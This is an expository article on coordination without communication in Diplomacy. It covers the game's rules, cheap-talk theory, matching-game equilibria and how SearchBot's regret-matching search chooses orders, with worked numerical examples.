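# Coordination without communication in Diplomacy and its variants

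## The game of Diplomacy and the question left open in 2020

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954 and first sold it in 1959. Each player controls one of seven countries, or powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The players draw lots for the powers, and after that the game has no dice, cards or other element of chance. All units have the same strength, so an attacker needs a second unit in the right place to push out even a lone defender, and that second unit often belongs to another player.

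AI researchers have worked on Diplomacy since the 1980s because, unlike chess and Go, it mixes cooperation and rivalry. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) described SearchBot, the first program to reach human level in the version where players may not talk. They ended the paper by asking whether similar search could work in versions that let players coordinate. What that would require depends on how the rules link one player's orders to another's.

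### Rules

The board has 75 land and sea provinces, and 34 of the land provinces contain a supply centre. Russia starts with four centres, the other powers start with three each, and twelve are neutral. Each centre maintains one unit, an army or a fleet. A game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. After the Fall turn, players take over the centres their units occupy, then build or remove units to match their number of centres. Whoever then holds 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. Otherwise the survivors can agree to a draw. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected more than 150,000 human games, about 60% of which ended in a draw.

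On every turn all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same moment. Each unit gets one order:

- Hold: the unit stays where it is.
- Move: the unit goes to a neighbouring province, which counts as an attack if another unit is there. A province has room for only one unit, so two equally strong units that head for the same place "bounce", and both stay where they were.
- Support: the unit stays put and adds its strength to a hold or move by another unit, whether its own side's or another power's.
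- Convoy: a fleet at sea carries an army from one coast to another. The fleet can belong to another power. In one example from Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the current official rulebook, an English army travels from London to Tunis in a single turn with the help of two English fleets and a French one.

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, give an example of support that contains most of what matters here. France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, Germany has one in Munich, and Italy has one in Piedmont. France wants Burgundy, which is empty and borders on Paris, Marseilles and Munich. If Paris and Munich both move there, it is one against one and they bounce. So France orders Marseilles to support the move from Paris. Now it is two against one, and Paris gets in. (If a German army had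 been holding in Burgundy, the same supported attack would have dislodged it, and it would have had to retreat or leave the board.)

Germany can't prevent this alone, but Italy can help by moving from Piedmont to Marseilles. Even though the attack doesn't take Marseilles, it cuts the support the army there was giving to the move from Paris, so the contest for Burgundy is one against one again.

Keeping France out therefore takes an order from Germany and an order from Italy on the same turn. If only Germany acts, France wins two against one. If only Italy acts, nobody contests Burgundy and the French army in Paris moves in. Neither order mentions the other power, and neither player sees the other's order before writing their own.

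The one exception to the rule about cutting support is that a unit under attack can't cut support for that attack unless it dislodges the supporting unit. Say Germany attacks Warsaw from Prussia, with support from Silesia. A Russian army in Bohemia can cut that support just by attacking Silesia, but the Russian army in Warsaw would have to dislodge the army there.

A player supporting a move must also name both the unit and its exact destination. If an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia and the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead, the support does nothing, and it doesn't turn into support for a hold. The player who receives support can't refuse it. So a player can help another player without warning, but the help only works if they guess the other player's order correctly.

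Diplomacy also has a very large number of possible moves. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and the orders of different units combine. In the research literature, an action is one player's complete set of orders for a turn, and a joint action is the actions of all seven players together. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that a single player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions. Anthony and colleagues counted the legal joint actions available in 21,831 human games and found about $10^{22}$ on the first turn, a median of about $10^{46}$ over all movement turns, and a maximum of about $10^{64}$. They estimate that a whole game can unfold in around $10^{900}$ ways, compared with $10^{123}$ for chess.

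Many of those combinations lead to the same position, since supporting a move that nobody makes changes nothing, but there are still too many for any program to go through. Programs that search therefore consider only a short list of plausible actions for each player, and they can evaluate a joint plan only if every part of it is on those lists.

### What the players may say

The main versions of the game differ in what players may say to each other, which Diplomacy players call "press".

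In full press, the standard form of the game, players talk freely and privately before each set of orders. Under the official rules, they have half an hour before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Promises are not binding and lying is part of the game, though Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* include a warning that players who lie all the time will end up without allies.

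In no-press Diplomacy, also known as gunboat, players can't send messages. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they have to infer each other's intentions from moves on the board.

Restricted press lies in between and is meant mostly for programs, which exchange proposals in a fixed form instead of sentences. DAIDE, a software framework from the Diplomacy community, has 14 levels of press. A program at the lowest level can't communicate, while one at level 20 can propose peace, an alliance or particular orders. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler system, in which two programs can agree on a contract that limits what each may do on the coming turn.

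The moves and their effects are the same in all three versions. A message changes the board only if it changes somebody's orders. (Other variants do alter the map or the goal. In Welfare Diplomacy, which *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses as a test, players earn points for having more supply centres than units.)

Because the rules stay fixed, comparing versions can show what talk adds. In the human games Paquette and colleagues studied, players supported other powers' units about equally often with and without private conversation. These supports made up 14.4% of all support orders in full press and 14.7% in no-press. Paquette and colleagues counted a support as effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it, and found that 23.6% of the supports between powers were effective in full press, compared with 7.7% in no-press. The comparison is observational,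 and different sorts of people may prefer different versions. Some of the ineffective supports in no-press were also probably useful as signals of goodwill. Still, the threefold gap fits the idea that talk helps mainly by getting the right orders to match, and much less by making players more willing to help.

### Scores and common interests

An outright winner gets the whole score and everyone else gets nothing. For draws, Gray and colleagues mostly use sum-of-squares scoring. If player $i$ owns $C_i$ centres, that player's score is

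$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where the sum runs over all players. Suppose three players survive with 16, 12 and 6 centres. The squares are 256, 144 and 36, which add up to 436, so the scores are 58.7%, 33.0% and 8.3%. Under draw-size scoring, the other common system, each of the three would get a third.

Either way the scores add up to 100%. In a two-player game that would leave no reason to cooperate, since one player's gain is the other's loss, but with more players, some can gain together at another's expense. If the two smaller powers in the example each take a centre from the leader, making the position 14, 13 and 7, their scores rise to 40.8% and 11.8%, and the leader's falls to 47.3%. They also have a more pressing reason to work together, because if the leader instead gained two centres, it would have 18 and they would both get nothing.

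Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, put this in general terms. When the total is fixed, no outcome can be better than another for everybody, but it can be better for every member of an alliance. One of their smallest examples is a game called Matching. Three players each choose one of two actions, A or B. If all three choose the same, they get 1/3 each. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose the third player always chooses A. Then the first two face these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

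| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0 |
| First player chooses B | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Both would prefer to end up at B together, but a player who chooses B alone gets nothing. Hughes and colleagues trained pairs of simple learning agents in this position, and the agents settled on A unless they had started out at B. In 54% of a sample of 1,000 random three-player games of a similar form, one player could put the other two in a dilemma by sticking to a fixed policy. The two would gain by working together, but greed or fear pulled them away from it. Diplomacy is much more complicated than these games, so the 54% figure doesn't carry over, but Germany and Italy faced the same basic structure in Burgundy.

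To compare two programs, researchers usually have one copy of the first play against six copies of the second, over many games. If the programs are equally good, the lone copy should average one seventh of the score, or about 14.3%. SearchBot averaged 51.1% against six copies of DipNet, the program that Paquette and colleagues had trained to imitate human moves. DipNet averaged 0.7% against six copies of SearchBot.

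The test is worth running in both directions, because six copies of one program share habits that the outsider lacks. A low score can come from bad tactics or from not fitting in with the other six. Percentages from different papers aren't always comparable, either. Anthony and colleagues, for instance, gave a full point for an outright win and, if a game ran out of time, split the point equally among the survivors regardless of how many centres each had.

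### Some terms from game theory

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each position. The probabilities matter because players give orders simultaneously, and a player who always does the same thing in the same position is easy to predict and exploit. A value function is a learned estimate of each player's final score from a given position. It lets a program evaluate the result of a turn without playing the game to the end.

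Self-play means training a program by having copies of it play one another. This works very well in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, if the game is balanced, sound methods find a policy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why this guarantee disappears when a program must cooperate with people, even with unlimited computing power. There may be any number of ways to cooperate, and people use only a few of them. They give the example of a program that learns to communicate only by talking to copies of itself, which would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

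A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, if $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s policy, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, and $V_i$ is player $i$'s expected score, then

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$.

In Matching, this settles little. With the third player fixed on A, it is an equilibrium for the other two to choose A, because a player who switched alone would drop from 1/3 to nothing. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose B, because a player who switched alone would still get 1/2. But if one follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, the one who chooses B gets nothing. In two-player games with a fixed total payoff, players lose nothing by choosing their strategies from different equilibria.

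One can also look for an equilibrium of a single turn, using estimated scores in place of the rest of the game. SearchBot, for example, computes an approximate equilibrium for all seven players on each turn and then plays its own part of it.

### The open question

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on the website webdiplomacy.net and averaged a score of 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for the average human. It ranked 17th among 901 no-press players on the site. In their conclusion, Gray and colleagues suggest searching more than one turn ahead and combining search with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). In their last sentence, they leave open whether similar techniques could work for "variants of Diplomacy that allow for coordination between agents".

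They don't define coordination, and the sentence has two plausible readings. The more natural one is that they meant versions with a channel for making agreements, that is, restricted or full press. They had just tested SearchBot in no-press, which has no such channel, and the wording suggests that no-press doesn't allow coordination.

But their own description of no-press doesn't quite fit that. They explain that experienced players often draw because the players coordinate to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. If players can do that in silence, coordination is already part of no-press, and a second question is whether search can find joint plans and keep to them when players can communicate only through their moves.

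Earlier in 2020, Anthony and colleagues had listed these two problems separately as future work: how programs can learn to signal their intentions through moves in no-press, and how they can handle negotiation in the versions with press.

Researchers have since worked on both. In no-press, Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of their program Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants in 2022, and the two had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. For versions that allow communication, Kramár and colleagues gave programs a way to agree on contracts, and Meta's program Cicero, also from 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary language. Neither line of work can simply replace the other, because a program that carries out negotiated plans well may be unable to arrive at a joint plan without words, and a program that wins in no-press may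 owe much of its score to tactics.

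## What coordination is, and how it differs from cooperation, communication and commitment

Two Diplomacy players may fail to help each other because they have nothing to gain together, have no way to pass on something important, or have no reason to believe each other's promises. They may also want the same thing and trust each other, but still write orders that don't fit together. People loosely use "coordination" to mean success in all of these respects. In the narrower sense, it means only fitting the orders together, which a program can fail to do even after solving the other problems.

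### Four notions and four positions

Cooperation means acting so that everyone involved ends up better off than they otherwise might have. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) defines it in much the same way. The group can be as small as two of the seven players. Suppose Austria has 17 supply centres and could take Munich, its 18th, if an Italian army in Tyrolia supported the attack. The two players can talk for as long as they like, they know which order Austria needs, and a referee would enforce any deal between them. Italy still has no reason to help, because Austria would win outright, take the whole score and have nothing to offer in return.

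Communication means giving another player information they can act on. Suppose Germany has captured Vienna and holds both Vienna and Munich with one unsupported army each. An Austrian army in Bohemia can attack either city, and an Italian army in Tyrolia can support either attack. Italy would welcome the capture of either city, and over several turns the two players have settled into a pattern of Austria attacking and Italy supporting. This turn Austria has plans that make Vienna the better target, but Italy can't see them on the board. Austria would only need to name the target, but no-press games don't allow messages.

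Commitment means making a promise or threat believable, either by changing what one will later want to do or by removing the option of doing anything else. Imagine an Austrian army in Trieste and an Italian army next door in Venice, each guarding a home centre. Both players could use the army elsewhere. If both armies leave, both players gain. If only the Austrian army leaves, the Italian one can walk into Trieste. If each attacks the other, neither moves, because two units can't swap places without a convoy. As long as a captured centre is worth more than whatever the army would do elsewhere, each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack, and both waste a turn. Talking doesn't solve this, and neither player is in any doubt about which orders would be better for both. What they need is a way to bind themselves. (In a real game the prospect of later turns does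 some of this work, since a player who breaks the truce makes an enemy next door.)

Coordination means matching your choice to someone else's when more than one match would work. Suppose the Austrian army is back in Bohemia and the Italian one in Tyrolia, with a lone German army in Munich, which borders on both. To take Munich, one of them has to attack and the other has to support. Both want Germany out, and each would rather help the other take Munich than see the attack fail. Just before the deadline, each sends the other a single message: "I'm attacking Munich, please support me." Each then has to guess whether the other will give way. If neither does, the two attacks bounce, and if both do, each supports an attack that nobody makes. In both cases Germany keeps Munich, even though neither player lied or refused to help.

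### Another way to divide the subject

Dafoe and colleagues sort the abilities that help agents cooperate under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate them with small games.

To see how coordination can depend on understanding, suppose two researchers each choose one of two problems to work on. One strongly prefers one of the problems, while the other will work on either as long as they work together. If the second doesn't know which problem the first prefers, they may choose different ones and both lose out.

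The Stag Hunt illustrates the role of communication. Two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and one who hunts hare gets 0 regardless. Knowing these payoffs isn't enough to tell a hunter which to choose, because both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. If one hunter can say "stag" and be understood, that can be enough for both to choose the stag.

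Commitment matters in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Talking may not help, since a driver can pretend not to hear. If one driver visibly locks the steering wheel, the other has no better choice than to swerve.

Institutions range from habits to constitutions. Conventions, such as driving on a particular side of the road, are at the informal end, and people follow them because everyone else does.

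Coordination comes up under several of the headings instead of having its own, which makes sense because the headings are for means and coordination is a problem that different means can solve. In the Munich position, both players already know the payoffs, so understanding them better wouldn't help. A message from one side would help, and so would a commitment. If Austria could show Italy a sealed order to attack, Italy's best reply would be to support. A convention would also work, such as having the power with fewer centres always attack.

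No-press Diplomacy removes most of these ways to coordinate. Players can't send messages. Dafoe and colleagues note that the most accessible way to commit oneself is to make a move that is hard to reverse, which reduces the risk of a mismatch when players move in sequence. Diplomacy players can't do this within a turn because they reveal their orders at the same time. They have to rely on conventions and on what they can work out about each other from earlier moves.

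The Munich position is also hard to reconcile with a claim from political science, reported by Dafoe and colleagues, that rational agents fail to cooperate only because of private information or an inability to commit. Neither player is hiding a fact about the position, and neither would go back on a plan once it was settled. Austria doesn't know only what Italy will do, and Italy can't decide that without knowing what Austria will do. Some scholars add a third cause, a prize that can't be divided, but others reply that the parties could always gamble for it if they could commit to the result. Munich is such a prize, and a gamble works very well there.

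### The matching game

The position reduces to a game with two players and two choices. Austria's payoff comes first:

| | Italy attacks | Italy supports |
|---|---|---|
| Austria attacks | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Austria supports | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, with 3 standing for gaining a supply centre and 1 for having a weaker Germany next door. The example leaves out other orders and Germany's possible replies. Economists call this structure Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a prize fight. The name "matching game" fits it better here, though it differs from the three-player game called Matching that Hughes and colleagues studied. In their game the two allies prefer the same outcome, whereas here Austria and Italy each want to be the one who attacks.

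An older edition of the official rulebook (Wizards of the Coast, 2008) shows the same attack, from Bohemia into Munich with support from Tyrolia, but with both armies belonging to Austria. One person writes both orders, so there is no coordination problem.

With two owners, there are two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, Austria attacks and Italy supports; Austria would drop from 3 to 0 by switching alone, and Italy from 1 to 0. In the other, the roles are reversed. If both attack or both support, either could gain by switching alone, so neither outcome is an equilibrium.

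There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise. Let $q$ be the probability that Italy attacks. On average Austria gets $3(1-q)$ from attacking and $q$ from supporting. Austria will only randomise if these are equal:

$$3(1-q) = q, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

By symmetry, Austria also attacks with probability 3/4, and each player's expected payoff is 0.75. Their orders match only 37.5% of the time. Most failures occur because both attack, which happens 56.25% of the time.

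Each player does badly here, since each would get 1 by always supporting if the other could count on it. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, notes that in Battle of the Sexes generally, the randomised equilibrium is worse for each player than even the fixed equilibrium that player likes less. He attributes the basic difficulty to symmetry. The players are in the same situation, but a good outcome requires them to do different things, so they need some way to know who does which.

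Randomising with a better probability doesn't help them much. If both attack with probability $p$, each expects $4p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half, where it equals 1. That choice isn't stable, because a player whose partner attacks half the time can expect 1.5 by always attacking.

Now suppose they both see the same coin flip. On heads Austria attacks and Italy supports, and on tails they swap. Their orders always match, so each has an expected payoff of $(3+1)/2 = 2$. Neither wants to deviate after seeing the coin, since the orders for either result form an equilibrium. Game theorists call a plan like this a correlated equilibrium. No pair of independent policies can give both players 2, because that would require the orders to match every time while each player is the attacker half the time.

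Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that two players can flip a coin without a physical one by each announcing "odd" or "even" at the same moment. One player gets their way if the announcements match, and the other does if they differ. If either player picks at random, the result is fair no matter what the other does. But the players still need a communication channel, and they have to agree on the procedure first.

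### Why finding an equilibrium isn't enough

The case for treating coordination as a problem of its own goes like this:

1. Orders have to match exactly. A support order that names the wrong move adds nothing.
2. More than one match is possible, and the partners may rank them differently.
3. The players write their orders at the same time, so neither can look at the other's and adjust.
4. Nothing in the rules says which match to choose.
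5. So a player who has found an equilibrium still doesn't know which one the others will play.

If Austria computes the equilibrium in which Austria attacks, and Italy computes the one in which Italy attacks, both calculate correctly but get nothing. This can't happen in a two-player game with a fixed total payoff, which is one reason search worked so well in poker before anyone tried it in Diplomacy.

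The disagreement about ranking in the second step makes the coordination problem worse, but the problem would exist without it. If a successful attack were worth 2 to each player, whoever took Munich, there would still be two fixed equilibria. Players with no way to choose between them would each randomise evenly and match half the time, for an expected payoff of 1. Simultaneous orders matter more than this disagreement. If Austria had to reveal its orders first, it would attack, Italy would support, and the game would be trivial.

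The fourth step is the easiest to challenge, because real positions are hardly ever symmetric. One power has more centres, or stands to lose more if Germany recovers, and players may treat such a difference as an obvious way to decide (a focal point). But there are usually several such differences, and they can lead to opposite choices. The players then have to choose the same tie-breaker, which is another coordination problem.

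Gray and colleagues tested whether separate runs of SearchBot's search might settle on incompatible equilibria. They computed policies in two independent runs, averaged them, and measured how much players could gain by deviating from the average. In the matching game, this test would expose a clash. If one run found the first fixed equilibrium and the other found the second, the average would have each player attack half the time, and each could gain 0.5 by always attacking. Across 28 simulated games, they found that the averaged policies were about as close to equilibrium as the individual ones.

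So two copies of SearchBot usually agree. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry, although an average over whole games could hide a few harmful clashes. We can't infer much from it about partners that aren't copies, because the runs started from the same imitation of human play, and a partner trained differently might not. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues later reported the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria, using a program that had learned without any human games.

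### Are messages just extra moves?

Versions of Diplomacy that allow talk may need no new ideas. A message is an action like any other, so a programmer can add a round of messages before the orders and run the same search on the longer game. Crawford describes games with communication as ordinary games whose payoffs have a special form.

Economists call talk "cheap" when messages are free to send, bind nobody, and can't be checked. Press in Diplomacy is cheap talk, since even a written agreement doesn't oblige a player to do anything. A game with cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. If Italy ignores Austria's messages when choosing its orders, Austria loses nothing by sending noise, and if Austria sends noise, Italy is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin call this a "babbling" equilibrium, and Crawford notes that it exists even when the players' interests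 are identical. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, there are no other equilibria when one player's gain is the other's loss, so the messages never carry information.

Adding messages therefore doesn't remove any of the old equilibria. Austria and Italy can babble and then play any of the three equilibria they had before. Messages also add new equilibria that differ only in what the words mean. In one, "I'll attack" means that Austria will attack, and in another it means that Austria will support. Either works perfectly, but only if both players use the same code. The standard methods for ruling out implausible equilibria compare payoffs, and all messages have the same direct payoff, so these methods can't choose between the new equilibria. A search over the longer game therefore has more equilibria to choose from and no better way of choosing.

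Farrell and Rabin think talk can be useful. They consider babbling, in which messages carry no information and listeners ignore them, absurd between people who share a language. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. They propose two tests. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out.

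"I'm attacking Munich" passes both tests. If Austria were going to support, it would want Italy to attack, so it wouldn't want Italy to believe this. And if Italy does believe it and supports, attacking is Austria's best choice. "My army is leaving Trieste" fails both, because Austria would like Italy to believe it whether or not it was true, and would still do better by attacking. So the babbling equilibrium is a much bigger problem for programs than for people. To talk usefully, a program has to get the meanings of words, and the habit of taking them at face value, from somewhere other than the payoffs.

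Even a shared language doesn't guarantee coordination, as the crossed messages about Munich showed. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, proved that in a symmetric equilibrium of this kind of game, talk helps but can't produce complete coordination if there is even a slight conflict of interest. In his model, both players announce a plan at the same time. If the plans are compatible, the players carry them out. If not, they announce again, and if they still have no compatible plans after the last round, they play the randomised equilibrium.

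In Munich, with one round of talk, each player announces an attack with probability 0.9. The chance that their final orders match rises from 37.5% to 48.75%, and each player's expected payoff is 0.975. More rounds bring the chance closer to 50% and the expected payoff closer to 1, without exceeding these limits, because each player mostly holds out in the hope that the other will give way. If they used a shared coin flip instead, each could expect twice that payoff limit.

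People do somewhat better. In the experiments Crawford surveys, which had the same structure but not necessarily these payoffs, pairs matched 41% of the time without talk, 55% with one round of simultaneous messages, and 63% with several rounds. When only one player could send a message, which broke the symmetry between them, pairs matched 95% of the time, almost always on the outcome the sender preferred. Part of this evidence comes from *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989), in which players stated which action they planned to take and one-way messages were also the most effective.

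The pattern is reversed in the Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome and only need reassurance. Crawford reports that pairs reached the better equilibrium 90% of the time when both could send messages, 53% when only one could, and almost never when neither could. A Diplomacy version would be two powers that both want to turn on a strong neighbour, but each fear being left to do it alone. Two-way talk is useful for such an alliance, but can be a waste of time when two powers are settling which of them gets Munich.

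A suggestion from a third party can also help players coordinate. In another experiment Crawford describes, the players couldn't communicate, but the experimenters publicly suggested an equilibrium. Coordination rose from 40% to 98% when the suggestion was fair and efficient, but was only 16% when it was unfair. This suggests that players need a common reference point that both are willing to use, and that a message is just one way to supply it.

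There is some disagreement about how people use messages to coordinate. Crawford's *Let's talk it over* (2017) reworks Farrell's analysis on the assumption that players think only a few steps ahead about each other, and its results partly support Farrell's assumptions about how players use language. Whatever the answer, messages are extra moves that a program can search over, but their usefulness depends on an interpretation that the search can't provide.

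### Common interests when the total is fixed

A more basic objection is that Diplomacy has no real cooperation to coordinate, because the total score is fixed and Austria and Italy are ultimately trying to beat each other too.

The fixed total doesn't matter much, because two players can still gain together at a third's expense. If Germany loses 4 in the matching game whenever Munich falls, the three payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, and Austria and Italy still face the same choice.

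With three or more players, it's impossible for everyone's interests to be completely opposed. If any change that hurts one player helps each of the others, then a change that hurts Germany helps both Austria and Italy, so the interests of those two can't be completely opposed. Dafoe and colleagues allow for one near-exception, a game that breaks up into separate duels in which no outsider can interfere. Diplomacy is far from this, because a support order lets a player interfere in someone else's fight. Anthony and colleagues likewise describe the dealings between pairs of players in no-press as very different from a zero-sum contest.

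The second half of the objection is stronger. Italy's payoff of 1 for supporting depends on what Austria does with Munich afterwards. A stronger Austria may be a useful ally against Germany in 1903 and the main threat to Italy in 1907, and if Austria already has 17 centres, Italy's help would let it win the game. So before two players can match their orders, each has to estimate whether matching is still worthwhile, and their estimates may differ.

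## Search that treats each player's choice as independent

SearchBot estimates the value of a joint plan to everyone involved well enough to beat most people at no-press Diplomacy. But its search chooses each of the seven players' actions separately, so it can find a good pair of orders for Austria and Italy without giving them any way to settle on the same pair.

### How SearchBot chooses its orders

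Gray and colleagues first trained a neural network on 46,148 human games from webdiplomacy.net. The network produces a policy that imitates human players, called the blueprint, and a value function that predicts each player's final sum-of-squares score. The blueprint learned only from players with above-average ratings and predicts about 63% of individual orders correctly. Paquette and colleagues had trained DipNet only on players who finished with at least seven centres. Gray and colleagues also included losing players' moves, because a program that searches has to predict them.

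On each turn, SearchBot goes through these steps:

1. It lists each power's most probable actions under the blueprint, usually five for every unit the power has.
2. It runs an algorithm called regret matching for 256 to 4,096 iterations, which gives it a policy for each of the seven players over the listed actions.
3. Whenever the algorithm needs the value of a joint action, SearchBot carries out the orders on a simulated board, lets all seven players follow the blueprint for another two or three movement turns, and applies the value function to the resulting position.
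4. It draws an action from its own policy and plays it. It does nothing further with the other six policies.

On the first turn Russia has four units and the others have three, so the lists contain 20 actions for Russia and 15 for everyone else. That makes 110 actions in total, but about 228 million joint actions. SearchBot samples joint actions instead of going through them all. In each iteration it draws one action for every player, then checks how each player's alternatives would have done against the six actions it drew for the others, which takes 110 evaluations.

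The lists can include orders that help another power. Gray and colleagues give an example of the search on the opening turn, with eight candidates per power. One of Germany's candidates has the army in Munich support a French move from Paris to Burgundy, and several of France's candidates include that move. So the search can find that the two orders work well together, but only because the blueprint gives both a high enough probability to make the lists.

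### Regret matching

A player's regret for an action is the total amount by which that action would have done better than the player's actual policy, over all the iterations so far. Regret matching chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If $R_i^t(a_i)$ is player $i$'s regret for action $a_i$ at iteration $t$, the player's policy is

$$\pi_i^t(a_i) = \frac{\max\{0, R_i^t(a_i)\}}{\sum_{a_i'} \max\{0, R_i^t(a_i')\}}$$

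If no action has positive regret, all of them get equal probability. After drawing an action for every player, the algorithm adds this amount to the player's regret for each action $a_i$:

$$v_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*) - \bar{v}_i, \qquad \text{where} \quad \bar{v}_i = \sum_{b} \pi_i^t(b)\, v_i(b, a_{-i}^*)$$

Here $a_{-i}^*$ is the set of actions drawn for the other players, $v_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, and $b$ ranges over player $i$'s listed actions. So $\bar{v}_i$ is the average payoff player $i$ would have received by following its current policy against those draws.

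The matching game illustrates how this affects coordination. If Austria's and Italy's orders match, the attacker gets 3 and the supporter gets 1. Otherwise, both get nothing.

All regrets start at zero, so each player attacks with probability 1/2. Suppose the algorithm draws an attack for both. Against an attack, attacking earns 0 and supporting earns 1, so the current policy earns 0.5 on average. Each player's regrets become −0.5 for attacking and +0.5 for supporting, so both support for certain on the next iteration. Against support, attacking would have earned 3. The regrets are now 2.5 for attacking and 0.5 for supporting, so each player next attacks with probability 2.5/3, or 5/6.

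Up to this point the players have been in exactly the same situation. The tie breaks when the algorithm first draws different orders for them, and on the third iteration there is a 28% chance of that. Suppose it draws an attack for Austria and support for Italy:

| Iteration | Chance that Austria attacks | Chance that Italy attacks | Orders drawn (Austria, Italy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | attack, attack |
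| 2 | 0 | 0 | support, support |
| 3 | 5/6 | 5/6 | attack, support |
| 4 | 1 | 7/11 | attack, either |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | attack, either |
| 6 | 1 | 0.37 | attack, either |

Austria's regret for supporting has fallen to −2, and it will become positive again only if the algorithm draws an Italian attack on each of the next three iterations, which has about a 12% chance of happening. Otherwise Austria keeps attacking, Italy's regret for attacking falls, and by the ninth iteration Italy supports for certain. This is an equilibrium, so further iterations won't change either player's choice.

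If the third draw had gone the other way, Italy would most likely have ended up as the attacker. Nothing about the position decides between the two results, only the random numbers used in the search. (SearchBot gives later iterations more weight and counts the latest one twice, which changes the numbers but doesn't make the game any less symmetric.)

Suppose Austria and Italy each run the search on their own computer, and each run ends at one of the two fixed equilibria at random. Half the time, the runs reach the same equilibrium, and one player gets 3 while the other gets 1. The other half, both players attack or both support, and they get nothing. Each player's expected payoff is 1, compared with 2 if they used the same coin flip to choose an equilibrium.

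They could get that 2 by using the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. Both would then compute the same result, with the seed as their shared coin. But SearchBot has to keep its seed secret, because it plays from the final iteration's policy, which often puts nearly all its probability on one action and would be easy to exploit if opponents knew it. Gray and colleagues argue that opponents who don't know the seed face the average policy over all the seeds the program might have used. They tested this on the opening turn by averaging the final policies from 1,024 seeds, and the averaged policy was about 23 times less exploitable than a single final policy. Keeping the seed secret protects the program well against enemies, but it also prevents a potential ally from predicting its choice.

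### What regret matching guarantees

A joint plan assigns a probability to every joint action. Game theorists have two main definitions of a plan that no player wants to depart from. Both are easier to understand by imagining a mediator who draws a joint action from the plan and privately tells each player their own part.

In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by disobeying after hearing their part. If $\mu$ is the plan, then for every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

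$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[v_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - v_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big] \le 0$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to opt out before hearing anything, and a player who opts out has to commit to a single action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[v_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[v_i(a)\big]$$

The coarse version allows some silly plans. Add a third order to the matching game, holding, which gives both players nothing whatever the other does. Suppose the mediator has Austria attack and Italy support 45% of the time, swaps the roles another 45% of the time, and in the remaining 10% has Austria hold while Italy supports an attack that never comes. Austria averages 1.8 by following the plan. It would average only 1.65 by committing to attack, and less by committing to anything else. Italy can't gain by opting out either, so this is a coarse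 correlated equilibrium. But whenever Austria hears "hold", it can work out that Italy is supporting, and it would get 3 by attacking. So it isn't a correlated equilibrium. (With only two orders per player, as in the original game, the definitions coincide.)

Regret matching leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium because regret compares a player's results with those of a single fixed action. Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of iterations, so average regret goes to zero. Once it does for every player, no fixed action would have done better on average than what the player did, so the record of everyone's play meets the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) explains that reaching a correlated equilibrium takes a stronger measure of regret, which also compares the player's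 results with those of rules such as "whenever I would have held, attack instead".

Independent choices can produce a correlated plan when play is averaged over iterations. If Austria attacks and Italy supports on half the iterations, and they swap roles on the other half, no single iteration requires a mediator, but the overall record matches that of a shared coin flip.

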